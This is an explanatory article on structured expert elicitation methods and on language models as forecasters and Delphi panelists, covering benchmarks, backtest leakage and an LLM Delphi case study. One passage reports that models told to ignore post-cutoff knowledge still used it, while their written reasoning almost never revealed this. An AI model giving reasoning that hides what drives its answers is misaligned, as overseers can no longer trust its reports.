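# Structured elicitation with language models for forecasting AI progress and risk

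## What are structured elicitation protocols, and what are they meant to prevent?

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for collecting numerical judgments, usually probabilities or ranges, from several people and combining them into one answer. The analyst decides in advance who answers, what they see of one another's answers, and how the answers are combined. Ecologists, engineers and public health bodies use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. Researchers have recently begun to replace some or all of the people in these procedures with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

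Structured elicitation is well suited to forecasts about AI. Forecasters can't answer a question like "By what year will AI do most AI research?" by computing a frequency from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. They can extrapolate trends, but people who know the trends well still disagree about where they lead. In *The Delphi Method*, a report on experiments at the RAND Corporation, Dalkey (1969) used "opinion" to mean beliefs between knowledge and speculation, which have some basis but also a fair chance of being false. The usual way to handle opinion is to have knowledgeable people discuss the question together, which works less well than one would hope.

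### What goes wrong in the room

Anchoring happens when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. For example, a researcher who would have answered 2045 might answer 2032 after reading a headline about 2030. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. Deference to status is easier to recognise. An engineer who has measured how often coding agents fail may keep quiet because a famous professor has already spoken. Dalkey listed the influence of dominant people first among the problems with face-to-face discussion, and remarked that how much a person talks has very little to do with how much they know.

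In groupthink, members of a group care more about staying united than about being right. For example, a committee that has half agreed on 5% keeps that figure because nobody wants to reopen the discussion. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, give the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Challenger explosion as examples of where groupthink can lead. Herding is similar but can happen without a meeting. Panelists herd when they move towards one another's estimates without new reasons or evidence to justify the change, as when someone at 40% sees that four others said 10% and drops to 15% without having heard an argument.

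Individual forecasters can be overconfident. One might give ten ranges with 90% confidence in each, only six of which contain the true value. Agreement in a group can make overconfidence worse, because people treat it as confirmation. Practitioners also worry about ambiguous questions, which do as much damage as bias. Two experts' forecasts of when AI will do "most AI research" may be a decade apart because one is counting lines of code and the other is counting ideas.

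Dalkey argued for using a group because, whatever the true value is, the median of the group's answers is at least as close to it as half of the individual answers are. If the answers fall on both sides of the true value, the median is usually closer than more than half of them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Yet he reported that in experiments at RAND and elsewhere, groups that had talked face to face were more often than not less accurate than the median of estimates made without any discussion. Structured elicitation protocols are designed to keep the cancelling of errors and the exchange of information while preventing the social effects of discussion.

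### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the central idea of Delphi, repeated estimates with controlled feedback, at RAND in 1953, and technology forecasting made the method popular in the following decade. The panelists in a Delphi study never meet. A facilitator sends each panelist a questionnaire, and each replies alone with an estimate and, in many versions, written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, which typically includes the median, the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers) and the reasons. Panelists answer again, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The median or mean of the last round is the group's answer.

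Panelists make their first estimates privately, so no one's number can anchor another's at the start. Anonymity guards against deference, because nobody can tell the professor's 10% from the student's. The controlled summary leaves out what Dalkey called noise, the part of a discussion that serves the members' interests and has little to do with the problem. Written reasons are Delphi's main protection against herding, because they give panelists a basis for changing their estimates other than the group's position. That protection is weak when the feedback consists only of numbers. A formula then combines all the estimates, including the dissenter's 40%, so nobody has to agree and much of the pressure behind groupthink disappears.

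### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a Delphi study shortened to two rounds, with one direct discussion among the experts between them. Its designers developed it in response to Australian government requests for better judgments about biosecurity, then refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes each step.

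The panelists, ideally ten to twenty people of varied background, first investigate the question alone and give a private estimate. For a probability, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The bounds come first so that panelists consider the case for extreme values before a best guess can anchor them. For a quantity, the facilitator adds a fourth question to counter overconfidence, asking how sure each panelist is that the truth lies within their range. The analyst then rescales every range to a common confidence level. For example, if a panelist gives a best guess of 20 and a range of 10 to 40 with 60% confidence, each side of the range grows by a factor of 80/60, giving an 80% range of about 6.7 to 46.7. The guide also recommends holding back background data until the first estimates are in, because people anchor on that data too.

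In the discussion, panelists see one another's figures under code names. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what would have to happen for the high or the low one to be right. The discussion is meant to share evidence and find out whether everyone has read the question the same way, not to reach consensus. Each panelist then makes a second estimate in private, which lets them revise their figures if the evidence has persuaded them, without having to give in to the majority. The analyst then averages the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately.

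One question in the guide asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count per two-minute tow at a site on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The first estimates averaged 10.16, because one panelist's estimate was far above the others, which were all 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Comparing the averages somewhat overstates the benefit of discussion, since the first-round median would already have been 0.5 or lower, but the example does show that discussion is good at catching large individual errors. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) quotes a participant on the same question who had entered 60 and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion.

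Researchers on AI risk have adopted the protocol. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using it to estimate the parameters of risk models, with a written rationale for every estimate and a median taken after the first round to limit the effect of outliers. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, 33 participants used it to score emerging issues in AI and national security.

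### SHELF and the Classical Model

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also begins with private judgments, but a facilitator then helps the experts agree on a single probability distribution. To make agreement easier, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts recognise the result as their own, but the process reintroduces some of the group pressure that Delphi and IDEA keep out.

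In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts do not discuss their answers. They answer the target questions, which the analyst wants to resolve, along with seed questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. Experts whose ranges on the seed questions were both reliable and narrow get more weight in the average. The drawback, according to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), is that all the weight often goes to a very small minority of the experts, and in many cases to one person, whose judgment then stands in for the whole panel's.

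### How to score a forecast

Testing whether these protocols help requires a measure of accuracy. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should happen, and about eight in ten of their 80% ranges should contain the true value. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them happen, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones will.

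The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event fails | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
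| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The two measures diverge in the bottom row. A Brier score on a single question can never exceed 1, while log loss grows without limit as a wrong forecast nears certainty, so one confident error can ruin an otherwise good record. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% can expect a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% or hedging down to 60% worsens the expected score to 0.20.

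A score on one question is almost no evidence of skill, since events that a good forecaster rates 80% likely will fail to happen one time in five. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, gave each participant 25 questions because earlier analyses had shown Brier scores to be unstable below about 20. Scoring also requires a known outcome, and a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 won't have one in time to be useful. Researchers can still compare a panel's answer with human experts' answers, but that measures agreement, and the experts may be wrong. They can also just record the answer, though doing so doesn't measure anything yet.

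### Do the protocols improve human judgment?

The evidence on Delphi is favourable but rather old. Dalkey's 1968 experiments asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, almanac questions such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Individual answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. In a direct comparison, two groups of five alternated between discussion and anonymous questionnaires over 20 questions, and the questionnaire median was more accurate on 13. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight, and Dalkey did not claim that the result was significant by itself. Over the whole programme, though, the group median improved with feedback more often than it got worse. Herding does not seem to explain all of the movement, because how far people shifted depended on their distance from the true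 answer as well as from the median. Presumably those with some real knowledge changed their answers less.

Rowe and Wright reviewed the later studies in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups beat statistical groups, meaning the averaged judgments of people who never interacted, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These counts weight small and large experiments equally and don't show how big the gains were. The review also found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and it warned that laboratory Delphis often differ from the original idea in panel expertise and type of feedback.

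The trials of IDEA are more recent and more detailed. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) tested it on geopolitical events, where it did well against a simple average and a prediction market (a market in which people trade bets on the outcome), although some of the differences were not statistically significant. In a trial about the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked 14 questions about the coming months, 13 of which they could later check. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after, a gain of one question out of 13. Neither self-rated expertise nor years of experience predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants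 were not the ones their peers had recommended. Pooling the estimates of all 58 people who finished did no better than the average group of five to nine.

Wintle and colleagues had 25 people, mostly early-career psychologists and graduate students, judge whether 25 published findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Discussion lowered the average Brier score by 0.03. Individual scores in the first round had ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Of the 625 judgments, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 did not change.

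That gain is real but modest, and it is hard to say what caused it. The reef study had no control group that revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's, so, as Hemming and colleagues acknowledge, a second look may explain part of the improvement. The replication study also lacked such a group, since it compared the same people before and after discussion. Bolger and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing other people's answers and reasons, and got a less encouraging result. For each of ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, they showed 252 people between 6 and 18 answers with reasons. At most a little over one answer in ten changed, and the changes for the worse roughly balanced the changes for the better. This was a hard test, however, because two thirds of the answers shown always contradicted the participant, whichever side was right, so the size of the majority carried no information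 and only the reasons could help.

It is still unclear which protocol is best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment with enough participants to compare IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model properly. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, found that SHELF outperformed both the Classical Model and equal weighting, but their panel had only three experts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from almanac facts and events that resolved within months. It is good reason to prefer a structured panel to a meeting, but a very weak basis for estimating how accurate such a panel would be about AI in 2045.

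### When the judge is a language model

A language-model forecaster is simple to build. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the question, the exact conditions under which the event counts as having happened, the current date, and an instruction to reason and then state a probability. The prompt may also assign a persona, such as "you are an expert in computer security". Some set-ups let the model search the web for more recent information. In tests on past events, the researcher then has to block everything published after the forecast date so that the model can't look up the answer. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt may yield 12% on one run and 20% on the next, so researchers commonly run it several times and take the median or the mean. The model returns a probability with written reasons, as a Delphi panelist does.

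A panel can also consist of language models, either several base models or one base model under several personas. Bolger and colleagues allowed for this when they noted that the judge who revises an opinion could equally be a chatbot. *Had enough of experts?* (2024), an early attempt to elicit quantitative expert knowledge from language models, described SHELF, Delphi and Cooke's method but used only single models, each answering without worked examples.

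Using language models instead of human panelists avoids several practical problems. Hemming and colleagues' guide advises no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day because experts tire, and allows two to six weeks for an elicitation. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants dropped out between rounds. A model does not tire or withdraw. It has no career to protect, and it cannot defer to a professor unless the prompt identifies one. Reruns are also cheap, which matters a good deal for research. Bolger and colleagues calculated that a traditional comparison of Delphi groups of five with groups of nine would take 840 people, which is probably why nobody has done it. With models, running that comparison or adding the control groups that the IDEA studies lacked is a matter of computing cost.

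A model also starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, unless the researcher supplies a record of them. The researcher can therefore ask the same model the same question with and without a number in the prompt and measure the anchoring directly, which is impossible with a person who has already seen the number. In the reef study, people mostly kept their first estimates, changing only about three best guesses out of 13. A model's first estimate can influence its second-round answer only if the researcher includes it in the prompt.

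The serious difficulty with a panel of language models is that its members learned from heavily overlapping collections of text, and several personas on one base model differ only in a few lines of instruction. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, that combining forecasts helps more when the individual errors are not highly correlated. Human panels have this problem too. The errors of Dalkey's student groups were larger than random scatter around the truth would produce, so the students must have shared some of their mistakes. If ten equally good panelists err independently, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the error to a tenth of one panelist's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and even with a hundred panelists it would still be about 50%.

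## How accurate are language models as forecasters?

Averaging can't remove the errors that panelists share, so the accuracy of a panel of language models depends heavily on the accuracy of its members. Researchers test a model's accuracy in two ways. In a live test, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, and researchers wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from the model. Backtests are much faster, but they can overstate accuracy so badly that live tests deserve most of the weight.

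### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a public benchmark on which AI systems give probabilities for 500 questions in each round. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, half of the questions in each round are dataset questions and half are market questions. Dataset questions apply a template to a published data series, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is now. Market questions come from sites where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

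Entrants answer different rounds, and some questions are much harder than others. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. The benchmark therefore ranks entrants by a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. On a market question, this is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market price was 70% and the event happened, the price scores 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, or −0.05 after adjustment. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other entrants did.

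In July 2026 the leading system came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability, so the leading system was already a small panel of models. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

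None of these p-values is near the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't show a significant difference between the four submissions and superforecasters. This doesn't establish that they are equally good, since a noisy enough comparison would find no significant difference between almost any two forecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but those questions suit software well because much of the work is looking up data and computing how often something has happened.

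The human baseline is small and dated. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered different questions, so the ranking depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round had appeared by early December.

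### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both problems in its FutureEval tournaments, where people and bots answer the same new questions in the same week. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten professionals ("Pros"), whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus compared the team of Pros with a team of ten bots, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

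The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days and never saw the Pros' forecasts. The Pros therefore worked somewhat like an IDEA panel in its discussion stage, but without first making private estimates. A team working this way is harder to beat than superforecasters working alone.

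The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. If the bots said 76%, the Pros said 80% and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.76/0.80), or −5.1. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This means they gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did on average, with an interval from about 5% less to about 2% more. The interval is stronger evidence of near-equality than a high p-value, because it limits how large the true gap could plausibly be. A year earlier the bots averaged −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41.

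| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the Pros' | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.91 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.99 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 1.00 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The Pros' lead in that season was far too small to distinguish from chance (two-sided p = 0.935), and so was the bots' improvement since spring (p = 0.784). The large change happened sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026.

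Individual Pros still generally did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions, and only two bots finished above the tenth. In summer, four Pros outscored every bot. These individual rankings are less reliable than the team result because ranking more forecasters makes it more likely that someone is misplaced by chance. Each Pro could also read what the other nine wrote, so an individual Pro's score probably reflects some of the team's judgment. In the team comparison, the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won.

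Much of the bots' recent progress seems to come from the software around the models. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which search for news, put it into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the answers. The prompt has the model state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for yes and no. One of these bots finished second of 96 in Q2 2025. In spring 2026 the best Metaculus bot, running GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173, the first time that none of them reached the top ten. Among these bots, letting a model reason for longer helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared.

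Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 blog post that set off much of the public argument, described the same gap. As of May, unmodified models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's crowd forecast but were still far below that of the professionals. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put ordinary models about six months behind the specialised systems. The gap matters for elicitation because a panel of ordinary models with personas resembles Metaculus's simple bots more than the tournament winners.

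Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest against people. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup as of late August. The cup had not finished, so the rankings could still have changed. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

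### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, responded quickly to the parity claim on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compares improving models with human forecasts from July 2024. The human forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise as news arrives. The company cited randomised trials in which teams outperformed individuals. It has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded part of it.

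Published scores have also caused confusion because they change with the difficulty of the questions. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant forecast of 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index was 75.6, just behind Cassi's system at 76.6. Their forecasts hadn't changed, and neither had their score relative to the market. Their index fell because it includes the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, which had risen by more than a third. Entrants' scores can be compared on the same day, but not reliably between dates.

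Most of the objection does not apply to FutureEval, because its human opponents were current, worked as a group and faced the same questions as the bots. *Not So Fast* had praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited the Pros' large leads in earlier tournaments. Less than six weeks later, Metaculus published the spring result, in which the Pros' lead had nearly vanished. But the Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and three days per question leaves little room for the long-run updating that the company considers essential.

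Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) has since provided some live evidence, although it included no AI forecaster. It compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 US elections the day before the vote. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters would have led either way. But 16 races on one night share a national swing, and the superforecasters had been more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so the result is weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be.

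### Copying the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench's prompts include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and complained that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were forecasting independently.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the accuracy of language models as forecasters using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. The "copier line" is the score an entrant would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged. On 11 August 2026, it was 70.9.

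| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The displayed price, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models lack the research tools that tournament entrants use, and without the market price they did hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. With the price they improved by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged. The human forecasters also had the price for all 90 of their market questions, and some mentioned it in their reasons. Superforecasters and Cassi's system both scored better than the price alone, which suggests that each added useful information to it.

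Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple comparisons, which is necessary because some of so many tests will come out favourable by luck. Before the correction, two forecasters passed the usual threshold for being more accurate than the price, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Chance alone would produce roughly two such results among the 90 or so forecasters whose results were compatible with no real difference from the price.

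Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system for leading a table built largely from the same results.

Competition can reward luck in another way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an entrant who guesses the winner of a close presidential election and bases every related forecast on that guess. This strategy fails completely half the time, but otherwise it beats an honest forecaster who hedges. Among hundreds of entrants, some are likely to have made such a bet, deliberately or not, and guessed right.

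Other analyses also found that beating the market price is hard. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) concluded from 25 rounds of ForecastBench that leading models add almost no information to the price, while the superforecasters in the single human round added about ten times as much. Murphy compared several systems with a baseline that uses only the market price and historical frequencies, with no language model. On 400 past questions, his own system beat this baseline by a significant 3.4 index points overall, but its 2.3-point lead on market questions alone was not significant. *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and gave market trackers as a main source.

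A system that repeats a good market price is still useful to someone who has not seen the price. But most questions about AI catastrophe have no liquid market, so a score earned with the price in the prompt is little guide to how well the system would forecast them. FutureEval is less open to this problem because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and the prompt for its own bots does not include a market price. However, the bots search the web and may find odds or crowd forecasts for similar events.

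### Tests on questions that have already resolved

Live tests are slow, so developers do much of their work with backtests, which are prone to leakage, where information about an outcome reaches a model that is supposed to be predicting it. The usual safeguard is to restrict a search engine to pages dated before the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this safeguard on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, retrieving roughly 100 pages for each. With Google's date filter, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cut-off for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

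The leaks happened in ordinary ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had been updated through 2023. An old article on North Korean missiles had a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023, which was the answer to the question. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission could also hint at the answer. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing the war that the question asked about.

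El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaked information by having one model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With only leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than guessing 50%. With pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer itself, its score was 0.108. This difference overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which they knew some page revealed the answer, and they removed the leak-free pages that would normally appear alongside it. But the difference is much larger than those between leading systems, so even a much smaller effect could change their ranking.

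Removing the leaking pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine ranks the remaining pages, and its rankings can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high, although the institute became famous only with the pandemic. The fact that a question can already be scored can also reveal its answer. If a researcher in 2025 backtests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a model given the test date can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one dataset were trivial for this kind of reason.

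A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cut-off date for the training data as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the date and place of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. They add that it might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

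*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they learned after a certain date when told to. It gave nine models 477 questions, some resolved before every model's training cut-off and some after. Without the instruction, the models were much more accurate on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. The remaining gap was larger in models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned a later event, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

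The models are unlikely to have done worse on the later questions only because those questions were harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cut-off in September, did worse on the same questions, at 0.204. On questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

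Careful backtests can greatly reduce leakage. Murphy used models whose stated cut-offs preceded the questions, filtered searches by date and had a second model screen the results. He also cut off the data tools at the forecast date and blocked the pages used to settle the questions. About 1.5% of the remaining search results still contained later information. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate of 1.37% in a sample of 10,000 filtered results. These rates are per page. If a system reads 20 results for each question and leaks occur independently at a rate of 1.37%, about one question in four will have at least one leaking page, although many such leaks will not reveal the answer.

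Newer models also have an advantage that isn't strictly leakage. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, notes of its own backtest that a model trained closer to the forecast date can search more precisely because its training data covers recent news better, even if that data contains none of the outcomes. If the newest model scores best in a backtest, this may be partly because its training data is more recent.

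### What the records cover

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events that resolved within weeks or months. The spring FutureEval questions resolved between January and May 2026 and covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries, the price of petrol and the global temperature in March. The AI questions included whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. A good record on these questions about companies is little evidence that a model can judge the chance of an AI-enabled attack. On ForecastBench, half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so their outcomes already look almost settled.

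Questions about AI risk are also often conditional, such as how much the chance of an accident would fall if governments required a certain safeguard. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute was preparing a better measurement.

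Forecasts of AI progress may be an exception to this good record. According to Alexander, both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. That miss alone proves little, but he describes a series of misses in the same direction.

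## How is a Delphi study run with language models, and does it recover known quantities?

ForecastBench and FutureEval can score forecasts because the answers to their questions eventually become known. People who build risk models also need numbers that no single event will reveal, such as the chance that a criminal group with a certain AI tool breaks into a hospital's network. Analysts have traditionally asked expert panels for these, but by early 2025 researchers were trying panels of language models instead. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel in which GPT-4o-mini played 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, including a technology futurist and a macroeconomist. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used text from language models in place of expert commentary.

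It is easy to get numbers from a panel of language models. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) also tested whether its panel could recover numbers that were already known, so its procedure is the most useful one to follow in detail.

### The procedure

The analyst first writes down the quantity to estimate, Q, and assembles an evidence package, E, of the background that a human panel would read. Each panelist is a language model with its own persona. For cybersecurity questions, Lorenz and Fritz used a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona also includes a way of thinking. For example, the reverse engineer works up from technical details, while the compliance officer applies standard frameworks.

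The rounds then run as in a human Delphi study, except that another model acts as the mediator. Each panelist gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The mediator summarizes the spread of estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming the panelists or recommending a value.

In symbols, panelist j's estimate in round r is

q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

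where M is the base model, πⱼ is the persona and F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ is the mediator's summary of the previous round. F⁽⁰⁾ is empty because there is nothing to summarise before the first round. At that stage, if all the panelists share a base model, only their personas and chance can make their answers differ.

The analyst then combines the last round's estimates, using the mean for ordinary quantities and the median when a few answers are far from the rest. If panelists give whole distributions, the analyst averages them with equal weights. The analyst must also decide whether panelists keep a record of their earlier answers. A record makes related estimates more consistent, but panelists may anchor on it. Lorenz and Fritz kept the record when they repeated human studies, because the human experts could also remember their answers.

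A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz's two-round study of ransomware took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

### One estimate through two rounds

One question in the ransomware study was how large the average ransom would be if attackers had an AI system of limited ability. According to the evidence sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about victims who pay, but it could also be read as being about all successful attacks, for which the average would be 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000.

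In the first round with Claude Opus 4.1, the defensive security specialist answered $575,000. The other four panelists had multiplied by the payment rate, or at least started from a similar figure, and answered between $170,000 and $180,000. The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and noted that one estimate was much higher than the others. In the second round, the specialist lowered its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

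This is herding, and the panelist that moved toward the others had interpreted the question correctly. The mediator could hardly have prevented it, because three of the other four panelists had calculated the $165,000 in their private reasoning but left it out of their written reasons, so there was no argument to pass on. The GPT-5.1 panel split in the same way, but its specialist kept its high estimate and suggested that the others had mixed in the payment rate. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten first-round estimates from the two panels were within 6% of $550,000.

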